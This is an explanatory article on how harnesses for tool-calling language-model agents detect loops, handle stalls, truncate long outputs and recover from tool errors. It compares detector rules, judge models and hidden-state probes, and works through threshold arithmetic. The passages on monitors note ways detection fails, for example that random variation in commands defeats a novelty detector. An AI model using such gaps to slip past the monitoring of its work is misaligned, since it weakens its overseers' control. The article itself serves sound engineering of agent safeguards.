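# Loop detection, output truncation and tool-error recovery in language-model agents

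## How a tool-calling agent runs, and how it gets stuck

Loop detection, output truncation and tool-error recovery are safeguards in the software that runs language-model agents. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search, that it can use repeatedly during a task. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

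An agent may take a hundred steps to fix one bug in a large codebase, often with nobody watching. Along the way it may repeat a command that has already failed, start a program that never finishes, print a file far too long to be useful, or hit an error that ends the whole attempt. Willison points out that agents usually recover from their early mistakes without help because the loop lets them try again. The safeguards are for cases where an agent doesn't recover on its own.

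### The agent loop

The model uses a tool by writing a structured request, a *tool call*, which names the tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name `bash`, which runs shell commands, and give the argument `ls`, which lists files. Separate software, not the model, then runs the operation and sends the result back. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract between the application and the model.

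That separate software is the *harness*: the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and controls when to stop. Some authors say "scaffold" instead. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle underlies most harnesses:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the history of the work so far.
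2. It sends the whole prompt to the model.
3. The model replies, either with a tool call or with ordinary text.
4. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it and collects the *observation*, the text that the tool returns. Error messages count as observations too.
5. The harness adds the tool call and the observation to the history and goes back to step 1. If the reply was ordinary text with no tool call, the loop ends and the text becomes the final answer.

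One pass through these steps is a *turn*. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer.) A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. Its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and observations, in order.

A run can end without a final answer. SuperCoder, the coding agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), also stops when it reaches its turn limit or after 30 minutes. A model's reply can also be cut off at its length limit, and a harness that checks only for the absence of a tool call would then treat the partial reply as a final answer. The Claude API therefore returns a stop reason with every reply, and Anthropic leaves it to the developer's software to handle the unusual ones.

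In the basic version of the cycle, the model's only record of the run is the history that the harness sends, so the harness has to send all of it each time it calls the model. None of the five steps compares a new tool call with the old ones, limits how long a tool may take, or checks how much text comes back. Whoever builds the harness has to add those checks.

### How the history grows

Models process text in *tokens*, which average about four characters in English. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window is one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the company's other recent models, and 200,000 for its older ones.

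How quickly does a run fill the window? Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, gives a formula for a harness that only ever adds to the history:

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of tokens in the prompt at turn $t$, and $C_0$ is the number of tokens in the starting prompt. For each earlier turn $j$, $o_j$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $r_j$ is the number in the observation.

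Take a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and suppose that every turn adds 500, say 200 from the model and 300 from the tool. Turn 1 reads 5,000 tokens, turn 2 reads 5,500, and turn 100 reads 5,000 + 99 × 500 = 54,500. That fits easily into any current window. The total for the run is another matter, because each turn reads the whole history again:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} C_t = 100 \times 5{,}000 + 500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 99) = 2{,}975{,}000$$

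Only 54,500 of those tokens are distinct, and the rest are repeats. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so the model reads 10,950,000 tokens in a run of 200 turns, nearly four times as many as in a run of 100. The four groups of coding runs that Kumar analysed had median lengths between 60 and 134 turns, so a run of 100 turns is not extreme.

Suppose one tool returns an extra 25,000 tokens after turn 10, which is roughly the most that SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, allows in a single observation by default. Turns 11 to 100 all read that output, which adds 90 × 25,000 = 2,250,000 tokens and increases the total tokens read in the run by about three-quarters. The same output after turn 90 would add only 250,000, because only ten turns would read it.

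Providers can charge less for the repeated tokens in these totals. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can store its computation for that part and reuse it. Kumar puts the usual price of such cached tokens at a tenth of the normal one. But cached tokens still count towards the window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested windows as small as 32,000 tokens. With a window of that size, the example run would end at turn 11, because the prompt would need 5,000 + 10 × 500 + 25,000 = 35,000 tokens.

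At 500 tokens a turn, the example run would take almost 2,000 turns to fill a million-token window. Long outputs still matter, though, because models use a full window less well than a nearly empty one. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, an effect called "context rot".

### Four failures in one run

The following run is invented, but every step is ordinary. An agent has to fix code that shows an online shop's customers the wrong order dates. It has a `bash` tool and a file editor, its model has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its harness has no safeguards. An engineer steps in whenever the agent gets stuck. Without this help, the run would not reach the later failures.

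By turn 8 the agent has found the file that formats the dates. At turn 9 it tries to run the tests but names a folder that does not exist, and the observation is a one-line error. The model sends the same command again at turns 10, 11 and 12. This is a *loop*, a repeated step or short cycle of steps that does not advance the task. Each repeat makes the model reread the whole history and adds another copy of the error to it. The safeguard against this is **loop detection**.

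The engineer types in the correct folder and the work continues. At turn 20 the agent starts the shop's web server to look at the order page. A web server is supposed to keep running, so the command never returns, and the harness keeps waiting for an observation. This is a *stall*. Unlike a loop, a stall adds nothing to the record. The model writes no tokens and the turn count doesn't rise, so a limit on turns can't end it. The harness needs a **time-out**, which both Codex CLI's shell tool and the `bash` tool that Fan and colleagues built accept as an argument.

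At turn 30, the agent looks for clues in the server's log and prints the whole file, which is 400,000 characters or about 100,000 tokens. This causes no error, but the next prompt has around 120,000 tokens, which leaves room for about fifteen more turns of ordinary size, and the few relevant lines are somewhere in the middle of the log. This is a *flooded context*. **Truncation** prevents it by cutting the output to a fixed size. Two related methods are *offloading*, which saves the long output to a file and gives the model a pointer to it, and *elision*, which replaces old observations in the history with short placeholders.

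The engineer deletes the log from the history. At turn 35 the model has worked out the right fix and calls the editor to replace one line. The editor requires the line in the tool call to match the file exactly, but it has an extra space. The editor raises an exception, a signal that something has gone wrong. No part of the harness catches it, so the harness crashes before the fix reaches the file. This is an *unhandled error*, and the safeguard is **tool-error recovery**, which begins with passing the error to the model as an observation. Even then an agent can fail to recover. If a download fails because of a brief network fault, a model may wrongly conclude that the package is missing and rewrite half the program to do without it.

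These failures can also make each other worse. A loop around a command that prints 3,000 tokens will add 60,000 tokens to the history in twenty turns, so if the harness misses the loop, the context soon fills up too. Each safeguard also carries a risk. Loop detection may stop an agent that has sent the same command five times to check whether a build has finished. A timeout may kill a command that has been silent for ten minutes because it is compiling. Truncation may remove the part of a log that contains the answer.

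Repetition has been a problem since the agent loop was introduced. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations while it looked up facts in Wikipedia, a pattern most agents still follow. The model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In a sample of failed runs that they labelled by hand, 47% failed because of faulty reasoning, a category that included these repetitions. They limited the model to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because more steps did not improve the results.

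Early agent frameworks also capped the number of steps. The agent executor in LangChain, a software library for building agents, stopped after 15 steps by default. LangChain's *max_iterations* entry warns that removing the cap "could lead to an infinite loop", and an older LangChain guide, *Cap the max number of iterations*, says the cap is there so that agents do not "go haywire". A cap eventually ends a loop, but it also ends runs that are going well. A limit of 15 steps would stop a typical coding run today long before the agent had produced a useful result.

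### Whose score it is

If the date bug had been a benchmark task, with no engineer to step in, the run would have ended in the first loop or, at best, in one of the later failures. In each case the dates would still have been wrong and the score would have been zero. A model with no understanding of time zones would have got the same score, although this model had the right fix by turn 35 and lost it because of a stray space.

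So a score measures a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together". It distinguishes the agent's harness from the *evaluation harness*, the software that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a pair, $\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, of a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a harness $\mathcal{H}$, and argue that performance is a property of the pair.

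A score depends on the harness as well as the model, but a developer choosing between two models, or an evaluator judging whether a new one is capable of something dangerous, usually reads it as a fact about $\mathcal{M}$. A harness that lets runs end in stalls and crashes produces a score that understates what the model could do in better software, while one that gets the model out of every loop may produce a higher score than a user with a plainer harness will get. Running every model in the same harness helps but doesn't settle the comparison, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Fan and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in one harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in a different one.

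## How frameworks detect loops

In the date-bug run, the agent sent the same test command four times and got the same error each time. An engineer reading the log would notice the loop by the third line, but a harness can detect it only after its developer has defined what makes two steps the same, how many repeats are too many, and how far back to look. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) found only simple rules for handling loops in three widely used agent frameworks: a cap on steps in LangGraph, limits and basic pattern matching in AutoGen, and five fixed patterns in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Research systems, including their own, try to judge whether the agent is making progress.

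### Fingerprints, streaks and windows

A rule-based detector first reduces each tool call to a *fingerprint*, a short string that is identical whenever two calls count as the same. To do this, it normalises the call by removing differences that have no effect. Models write their arguments as JSON, a text format made of named fields whose order doesn't matter, so sorting the fields and stripping the extra spaces gives two equivalent calls the same text. A *hash function* then turns that text into a string of fixed length, which is always the same for equal texts and practically never the same for different ones.

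*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a loop detector in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The detector runs each call's tool name and arguments through MD5, a common hash function. The resulting hash has 32 characters even if the call contains a 500-line file, so comparing it with the hashes of earlier calls takes almost no computation.

The right amount of normalising depends on the tool. OpenRouter's guide *Doom-Loop Detection* describes `loopKey`, a setting in the company's agent library that lets developers define which calls count as the same for each tool. For a web search, they can ignore capitalisation and outer spaces, so that "Cats" and " cats " count as one query. Shell commands need to keep their capitalisation because file names are case-sensitive on most servers. Developers can also exempt a tool completely, which makes sense for one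 that checks the status of a job.

Write $a_t$ for the tool call at step $t$, $\kappa$ for the normalisation and $h$ for the hash function. The fingerprint is $f_t = h(\kappa(a_t))$. The *streak rule* fires at step $t$ when the last $k$ calls are identical:

$$f_t = f_{t-1} = \dots = f_{t-k+1}$$

The *window rule* fires when the newest call makes up at least $k$ of the last $W$ calls, counting itself:

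$$\left|\{\, i : t-W < i \le t,\ f_i = f_t \,\}\right| \ge k$$

The `pydantic_deep` agent framework, documented in Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, uses a streak rule with $k = 3$. OpenDev uses a window rule with $k = 3$ and $W = 20$. One different call among the repeats breaks a streak but has little effect on the count in a window.

Setting $k = 2$ would catch loops soonest because it would flag any single repeat within the window, but it would also flag ordinary work. A good agent reruns the same tests after an edit, rereads a file after changing it, and lists a folder again after adding something to it, all of which repeat earlier calls with identical arguments.

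Even $k = 3$ is fairly sensitive. Suppose a healthy agent sends the same test command every $m$ calls. Its latest $k$ test runs span $(k-1)m + 1$ calls, and the window rule fires if they fit into the window:

$$(k-1)\,m + 1 \le W$$

With OpenDev's numbers this becomes $2m + 1 \le 20$, so the rule fires for any $m$ up to 9. Running tests once every nine calls is not especially frequent, so a rule with these settings should flag many healthy runs. The same inequality also gives the longest loop that the rule can detect. In a loop that cycles through $m$ different calls, each call recurs every $m$ calls, so OpenDev's rule detects cycles of up to nine calls. As long as the fingerprint covers only the call, widening the window to catch longer cycles also makes the rule flag test runs that are further apart.

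*DeLoop* (2026), a paper on loops in long tasks, gets around this by including the observation. The signature of a step is the pair $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, and step $t$ is a *repeat* if any earlier step had the same signature:

$$x_t \in \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\}$$

An identical call that returns a different result doesn't count as a repeat. In one of the paper's examples, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent sends the same search three times without marking the server it found, so it gets the same coordinates each time, and the last two searches are repeats. If it had marked each server after finding it, it would have learned something new from each identical search.

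A tool's output is only available after the tool has run, so a harness that uses it to detect loops can't block a repeated call in advance. Many outputs also contain details that change between runs, such as how long tests took or when files in a folder were last modified. A detector that compares these outputs exactly will treat repeated steps as new ones.

### OpenHands' five patterns

OpenHands combines several rules and runs them by default. The current documentation of OpenHands lists five patterns:

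1. The same action gives the same observation four times.
2. The same action ends in an error three times.
3. The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress (a "monologue").
4. Two different action-observation pairs alternate for "6+ cycles".
5. Context-window errors keep recurring.

The entry on alternation is ambiguous. If a cycle is a full A-B round, the detector fires after twelve calls, but six calls is the likelier meaning. An older version of the OpenHands source code compares the last six action-observation pairs and requires every second one to match, so it fires after six calls in the pattern A-B-A-B-A-B. The current version makes the number a setting, which the OpenHands API reference describes only as a count of repetitions before triggering. The project moved its agent code from the old repository to the current one in 2025, and the number six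 probably came with it.

In the older code, a repeated action that ends in an error counts as a loop even if the three error messages differ, except for syntax errors in Python cells, where the error line must be the same. Its monologue rule requires three identical messages with no observation between them. The current documentation no longer mentions identical wording, and Agent Camp's *OpenHands 源码剖析*, a Chinese walk-through of the source code, illustrates the pattern with three differently worded messages.

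The context-window pattern concerns the harness more than the model. When the history gets too long, OpenHands *condenses* it by replacing older parts with a summary. If the result is still too long, it condenses again, and can keep doing so forever. The older code reports a loop if the run has had at least ten condensations and two of the last ten had no other steps between them. Ordinary condensations in a long run are separated by other steps.

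The choice of fields to compare matters at least as much as these counts. The current detector compares actions by tool name, content and thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before the call. It compares observations by tool name and content, and errors by their messages. It ignores event IDs and timestamps. Including the thought is surprising because many models word their reasoning a little differently each time. If a model writes "Let me run the tests" before one call and "I'll try the tests again" before the next, the detector treats the calls as different actions even if the commands are identical.

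For terminal commands, the older version compared only the command and its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes (zero means success). It could therefore detect a loop even when run times varied. But if an agent checked on a build four times and got exit code zero each time, the detector reported a loop even if the output had gone from 20% complete to 80%. The current version would let that agent continue, but it would also report a loop if all four checks returned "still building". Agent Camp's claim that the detector fires only when an agent is really stuck is therefore overstated.

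The current detector scans a limited number of recent events and restarts its count after each user message, since a new instruction may be a good reason to repeat a step. However, in the code that Agent Camp quotes, the harness answers certain malformed tool calls with an error that it records as a *user* message. Each such error restarts the count, so the detector would never fire on a run that consists only of the same malformed call. OpenRouter explicitly counts repeated calls with empty or invalid arguments as a streak, like any other repeated calls.

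### One run through four detectors

The following run is a made-up example. The agent has three tools: `bash`, a file reader and a file editor. Its model writes no thoughts. Each detector records what it finds but does not stop the run.

| Calls | What the agent does | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the date tests | Two tests fail |
| 2 | Reads `dates.py` | The file |
| 3 | Edits `dates.py` | Edit applied |
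| 4 | Runs the date tests | One test fails |
| 5 | Edits `dates.py` again | Edit applied |
| 6 | Runs the date tests | A different test fails |
| 7–12 | Reads `settings.yaml` and `dates.py` alternately, three times each | The same two files every time |
| 13–16 | Runs `convert.py` on four different dates | The same error every time |

Calls 1 to 6 are normal work and calls 7 to 12 are a loop. Calls 13 to 16 could be either, because the agent may be checking whether the error depends on the date, or it may have nothing else to try.

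OpenRouter's rule keeps a separate streak of identical calls for each tool. Calls to other tools don't reset the streak, but a call to the same tool with different inputs does. Identical calls within a single turn count as one, because the model hasn't yet received any of their results.

| Detector | Calls 1–6 | Calls 7–12 | Calls 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vstorm: three identical calls, or A-B-A-B | Nothing | Fires at call 10 | Nothing |
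| Bui: three matches in 20 calls | Fires at call 6 | Fires at call 10 | Nothing |
| OpenRouter: streak per tool | Streak of three at call 6 | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenHands, older version | Nothing | Fires at call 12 | Nothing |

Two of the four detectors raise a false alarm at call 6, where the agent runs its tests for the third time. OpenDev's detector counts every occurrence of the test command in the window. OpenRouter's streak for `bash` also reaches three, because the agent used only other tools between test runs. If the agent had made its edits through `bash`, as some agents do, each edit would have reset the streak.

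OpenRouter's rule then misses the real loop because both files go through the same reader, so each call has different inputs from the last one and the streak never gets past one. If the agent had alternated between two different tools, each tool would have built up its own streak. Vstorm's rule detects the loop two calls before OpenHands does, but it also flags any agent that switches back and forth between two files twice.

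### What exact matching misses

No rule fires on calls 13 to 16, because the date is different each time. OpenRouter lists loops with changing inputs first among the things the detector can't catch, and gives the example of a model that makes up a new timestamp for every call. A developer can use `loopKey` to leave out the field that changes. Leaving out the date here would make calls 13 to 16 count as a streak of four, but it would do the same to a sensible test of four different dates. The developer has to know in advance which arguments to ignore, which is fairly easy for a search tool but hopeless for a shell.

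OpenHands' rules also miss longer cycles. They cover a single repeated step and a cycle of two, so an agent that repeats three steps, A-B-C-A-B-C, matches none of them. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that control a computer by mouse and keyboard, uses a longer window for cycles than for simple repeats, covering at least the last eight actions plus the one the agent has just proposed. The minimum window of nine actions is too short to hold a five-step cycle twice, so a developer who wants to catch one has to enlarge it.

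A detector can catch cycles of any length by measuring the share of the last $W$ calls whose fingerprints had not appeared earlier in the run. This share is close to 1 when an agent is exploring a codebase. When an agent is stuck in a cycle, the share falls to 0, but only after $W$ calls in a row without a new fingerprint, so the detector responds slowly. It also has to store every fingerprint from the run, though this takes little memory. If the agent adds a random number to each command, the share stays at 1 and the detector misses the loop.

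Models can also send several tool calls in one reply. The contributor CLFutureX (2025) pointed out that OpenHands' rules compare individual actions and suggested grouping them by reply. The existing rules do detect a reply with calls A and B sent three times, because the resulting A-B-A-B-A-B sequence matches the alternation pattern, but they miss the three-step cycle produced by repeating a reply with three different calls. An OpenHands maintainer answered that all the existing rules came from loops the project had run into, and that the best models "hardly get stuck anymore". The maintainer asked for a log of a real case, but CLFutureX had reasoned from the code and had none.

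That exchange took place in November 2025 and concerned the kind of loop the rules describe. An agent can also make no progress without repeating itself. It might rewrite one function in five different ways that all fail for the same reason, or read file after file with no plan. Every call and observation is new, so comparing steps will not reveal the problem. To detect it, the harness needs some estimate of progress.

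### A second model as judge

The obvious way to get such an estimate is to show a language model the trajectory and ask for one. Khan and Khan call their version the LLM-based Companion. After every second step, it receives the agent's three most recent steps and labels them as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. It also gives a one-sentence reason and, if needed, advice for the agent. The whole reply is limited to 80 tokens. If the label calls for it, the harness inserts the advice into the agent's context. The Companion and the agent both use Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google.

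OpenHands also offers a "critic" that evaluates the agent's actions and messages while it works. The OpenHands server reference page *Get Conversation* labels the feature experimental and warns that it may affect performance, especially if the critic checks every action.

CANDID calls its judge less often. A rule first checks whether the proposed action would extend a recent repetitive pattern. The harness calls the model only when the rule matches, and sends it the task, the current screenshot, the recent trajectory and the proposed action. The model then determines whether this is a loop and whether the agent should change its strategy. The harness intervenes if either answer is yes. These checks happen before the proposed action runs, so the agent doesn't waste a step on it.

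In a hypothetical case, the rule fires in 80% of looping runs and 20% of healthy ones, and the model then confirms 90% of those real loops and 10% of the false alarms. The combined detector catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the loops and wrongly flags 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of healthy runs. That is a very good tradeoff if false alarms are the main concern. However, the detector misses runs that vary their actions without making progress, because the rule never fires on them and so the model never checks them.

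In both CANDID and the LLM-based Companion, the same model does the task and judges whether it is stuck in a loop. This may well be good enough, because a loop is easier to notice when reading a trajectory and being asked directly about loops than in the middle of the work. But if the model has misunderstood the task, it can make the same mistake when judging.

### Probes on hidden states

Khan and Khan's second design uses a *probe* instead of asking the model questions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. This probe predicts whether the agent's work has degraded, a category that combines looping, drifting and being stuck.

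Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and its hidden states have 2,560 numbers each. The probe averages the hidden states of the last ten tokens at one layer into a vector $\phi$ and computes

$$P(\text{degraded}) = \sigma(w \cdot \phi + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The harness checks every second step and inserts advice when the result is above 0.55. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds a single multiplication of vectors. Khan and Khan measured no extra running time, compared with about 11% for the LLM-based Companion.

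They trained probes at four layers and got the best result at layer 28, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.840. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen degraded step higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result comes from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. With 2,560 weights to fit, every probe separated its training examples perfectly, as expected even if the hidden states held nothing useful. The other layers scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on the same examples, and reporting the best of four makes the result look a bit better than it is. The labels came from the LLM-based Companion, so at best the probe has learned to predict how a small model labels its own steps.

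In a separate session, Khan and Khan tested whether the probe helps. They gave the agent six tasks and ran each task three times under each condition: no companion, the LLM-based companion, and the probe. The agent had no tools. It reasoned for six steps about a philosophical puzzle or a design question, and the same model scored the quality of the result. The table shows the effect on quality as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores with and without a companion, divided by the standard deviation.

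| Task | Expected problem | LLM-based | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | Drifting | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drifting | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database choice | None (clear end point) | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | None (clear end point) | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The probe averages +0.47, or +0.16 without the liar paradox, and the LLM-based Companion averages +0.05. With three runs per cell, differences of this size could easily be noise. Khan and Khan saw a sign of this in several experiments where the companion never intervened, yet the runs scored at least as well as those without it. They call this a "presence effect" and list random variation, the most plausible explanation, among the possible causes.

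The AUROC of 0.840 was also measured on a tiny sample from a different session than the quality results in this table. The session behind the table, the second, yielded only 3 degraded examples out of 32. That is too few to calculate a cross-validated score, so there is no usable measure of how well the probe detected degradation in that session.

Khan and Khan conclude that companions help with loop-prone and open-ended tasks and do nothing or some harm on structured ones. Their per-task numbers don't support this. For the two structured tasks, they report an average of −0.29 for the LLM-based Companion and 0.00 for the probe, but the values in their table average −0.025 and +0.365. For the loop-prone tasks, they report +0.37 for the LLM-based Companion, but the table gives −0.055. They acknowledge most of the work's limits and present it as a feasibility study, which is the right way to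 read it. It shows that such a monitor can be built and run with almost no overhead, but leaves open whether it can detect loops in an agent that calls tools.

A probe also requires access to the hidden states, which developers have if they run an open model on their own machines. Developers who send prompts to a company's model over the internet usually get back only text, so a judge model is the practical choice for them.

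### Entropy and periodicity

Two other methods examine the token stream. Khan and Khan describe each in one sentence, and their reference list has only placeholder identifiers for the two papers, so the descriptions deserve some caution.

ERGO, as they describe it, monitors the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as a sign of degradation. Before each token, the model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every token that could come next, and the entropy is

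$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one token is certain and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely. Models give text a higher probability each time they repeat it, so entropy should fall towards zero in a verbatim loop, while it may rise when a model is confused. Neither change is conclusive. For example, a model copying a line from a file in order to edit it is also almost certain of every token.

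SpecRA searches for periodic patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into regular waves. A passage that repeats every 40 tokens produces a peak at one fortieth of a cycle per token, so the detector works without being given the loop's length beforehand. The computing time grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ tokens, which is fast.

OpenRouter's text check is simpler. It looks for a phrase that repeats at the end of one response, or for a response identical to the one before. Like the Fourier method, it is meant to catch a model repeating the same words, and it misses repetition when the model rephrases. These methods are of little use for detecting loops in tool use. The loop in calls 7 to 12 of the invented run consists of short, well-formed requests with two whole files in between, and each request is normal text on its own.

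### Cost, delay and reliability

Comparing fingerprints takes negligible time and no tokens, but a judge model can add noticeably to the cost of a run. The example run from the previous section has 100 turns of 500 tokens each after a starting prompt of 5,000. A judge that reads the last three turns after every second turn makes 50 checks of about 1,500 tokens, or 75,000 in total. The agent reads 2,975,000 tokens, but most are repeats billed at a tenth of the price, so its input costs as much as about 347,000 tokens at full price. The judge's excerpt is different each time and gets no such discount, so its input costs about 22% as much as the agent's, although it reads only 2.5% as many tokens. Using a cheaper model would reduce this cost, as would calling the judge only after a rule has fired, which is what CANDID does.

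Three turns are also too few to show an A-B-A-B pattern, so this judge might miss an alternation that Vstorm's rule catches for free. Showing the judge 20 turns would fix that but cost nearly seven times as much.

Rules take longer to detect complicated loops. A single repeated call triggers Vstorm's streak rule at the third call and OpenHands' first pattern at the fourth. For a cycle of nine calls, OpenDev's rule fires at call 19, when the first call in the cycle occurs for the third time. A judge model that runs every other turn could in principle detect the loop much earlier, if it is capable enough and the excerpt it reads is long enough. But the agent has to wait for each check unless the judge runs in parallel.

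One advantage of rule-based detectors such as OpenRouter's is that they always give the same result for the same transcript. A developer can run a new rule over a thousand stored trajectories and read the steps around every alarm before switching the rule on. A language-model judge that samples its answers can label the same steps "looping" on one run and "on track" on the next, so the developer has to run it several times on each trajectory to estimate its false-alarm rate.

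## Setting detection thresholds and responding to a detected loop

A detector that counts repeats needs a threshold, and the harness needs a response for when the detector fires. The two choices depend on each other. If an alarm only adds a line to a log, the detector can harmlessly fire on every repeat, but if an alarm ends the run, each false alarm may throw away a task that the agent was about to finish.

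### What a false alarm costs

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets permanently stuck in a loop in 50 of them. The other 950 runs are healthy, and 60% of them succeed. All 50 stuck runs reach five identical calls. Of the healthy runs, 76 reach three identical calls, perhaps because the agent is waiting for a build, and 19 of these reach five.

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are really stuck:

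$$\text{at three: } \frac{50}{50+76} \approx 40\% \qquad \text{at five: } \frac{50}{50+19} \approx 72\%$$

Suppose the harness ends every run that the detector flags. The stuck runs would have failed anyway, so ending them leaves the score unchanged. Ending 76 healthy runs loses 76 × 0.6 = 45.6 successes, which lowers the score by 4.6 points, from 57.0% to 52.4%. With a threshold of five, the harness loses 11.4 successes, or 1.1 points.

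The lower threshold saves very little in return. If each loop starts at turn 41 and the harness allows 300 turns, the 50 stuck runs would waste 13,000 calls without a detector. Ending them at the third identical call saves 12,850 calls, and ending them at the fifth saves 12,750. Even a threshold of 20 would save 12,000. A low threshold for ending runs therefore makes sense only if a single call can do harm or uses a lot of compute, for example if each one sends an email or starts an hour of computation.

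The answer changes if the harness only sends the model a reminder. Suppose the reminder frees 30% of the stuck runs and 40% of those then succeed, which adds 50 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6 successes. Suppose it also ruins 5% of the healthy runs that receive it and would otherwise have succeeded. That loses 2.3 successes at a threshold of three and 0.6 at five, so the score rises by about 0.4 and 0.5 points respectively. At a threshold of three, the reminder would have to ruin 13% of those healthy runs to cancel the gain. A precision of 40% is therefore acceptable if the detector only sends reminders, even though it is bad if the detector ends runs.

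A run can repeat a call and still succeed. *DeLoop* counts a run as looping if it contains even one repeated call with a repeated result. When the harness compressed the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Ending runs at the first repeat would have cut off the just over half of its looping runs that succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, the failure rates were 85% and 68%.

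Repetition can be a much worse sign in other settings. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested Jev, a small and fast decision model, in text-based environments, and counted an action as repetition from the third time Jev took it in the same observed state. In one environment, MapReader, Jev solved all 36 tasks without repetition and only 3 of the 64 with it. Some of those 64 tasks were probably harder to begin with, but intervening when repetition was first counted would have put only those 3 successes at risk.

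### Documented defaults

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, has some of the highest published thresholds. Its *Tool-loop detection* guide lists them, along with a separate guard for runs whose history has just overflowed. The table compares these thresholds with the defaults of four other harnesses.

| Harness | First response | Blocks the call | Ends or pauses the run |
|---|---|---|---|
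| Vstorm | Asks the model to try another approach at 3 | No | Ends it at 3 if the developer chooses this instead |
| Bui (OpenDev) | Warns at 3 matches in 20 calls | At the same point | Pauses to ask the user after a further repeat |
| OpenRouter (off by default) | Logs at 2 | At 3 | Ends it at 6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Reminds at 5 identical calls | No | Ends it at 8 identical *failing* calls |
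| OpenClaw (off by default) | Warns at 10 | At 20 if the results are identical too; overall limit at 30 | Ends it at 3 identical calls and results just after an overflow |

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues use a streak rule and OpenClaw looks for patterns in the last 30 calls. Still, most of these harnesses start with mild responses and wait longer before taking drastic ones, which fits the arithmetic above.

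OpenClaw's overflow guard is on by default and is much stricter than its other rules. When the history no longer fits in the context window, the harness compacts it and tries again. If the agent then makes the same call with the same result three times, the harness ends the run. A low threshold is easier to justify here because loops are more common after compaction. In *DeLoop*, the share of Qwen3-8B runs that contained a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps.

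The guides from OpenRouter, Vstorm and OpenClaw give no data to support their numbers. *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, describes its loop threshold as a small integer "not derived from data".

### Polling and repeated tests

Repetition is normal when an agent *polls* a job, meaning it keeps checking whether the job has finished. A detection rule that ignores the results of these checks will flag them as a loop, as OpenHands' older version did with checks on a build.

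Fan and colleagues' detector has this problem. After five identical calls that haven't all failed, it sends the model the message "you already have this result", which is false if the build has progressed. The rule for ending runs is safer because it counts only failures, but it can still end a run wrongly. Their `bash` tool treats any non-zero exit code as an error, and many commands that check whether a server is ready return such a code until it is. If an agent checks eight times while a slow server starts, the rule would end the run.

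The OpenClaw harness issues a warning for repeated calls and blocks them only if their results are identical as well. For shell commands, it compares the output, exit code, status and whether the command timed out, but ignores the duration and process number. It has a separate detector for known polling tools.

Comparing the results of repeated calls prevents many false alarms. In *DeLoop*'s runs with summarised histories, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, and a rule that fired on every repeated call would have wrongly flagged all of these. Looser matching would add false alarms. *DeLoop* also counted near-duplicates, such as calls with slightly different arguments. In runs with the full history, these were more common in tasks the agent solved than in those it failed, so a detector that flagged them would often have interrupted useful exploration.

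A slow build that keeps returning "still building" looks like a loop. The number of calls doesn't show how long the agent has waited, because twenty checks may take ten seconds or ten hours. A limit on waiting time suits polling better than a limit on calls.

The same tests may fail again after an agent edits the code. Fan and colleagues' streak rule never fires in this case because each edit resets the count, even if the edits are useless. *IACDM* counts failing test runs and resets the count when the tests pass or the agent records a diagnosis that names the cause. Once the count passes the threshold, the harness blocks further test runs. This allows ordinary debugging, although a model that is going in circles can probably produce a plausible diagnosis every time.

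### Calibrating a threshold

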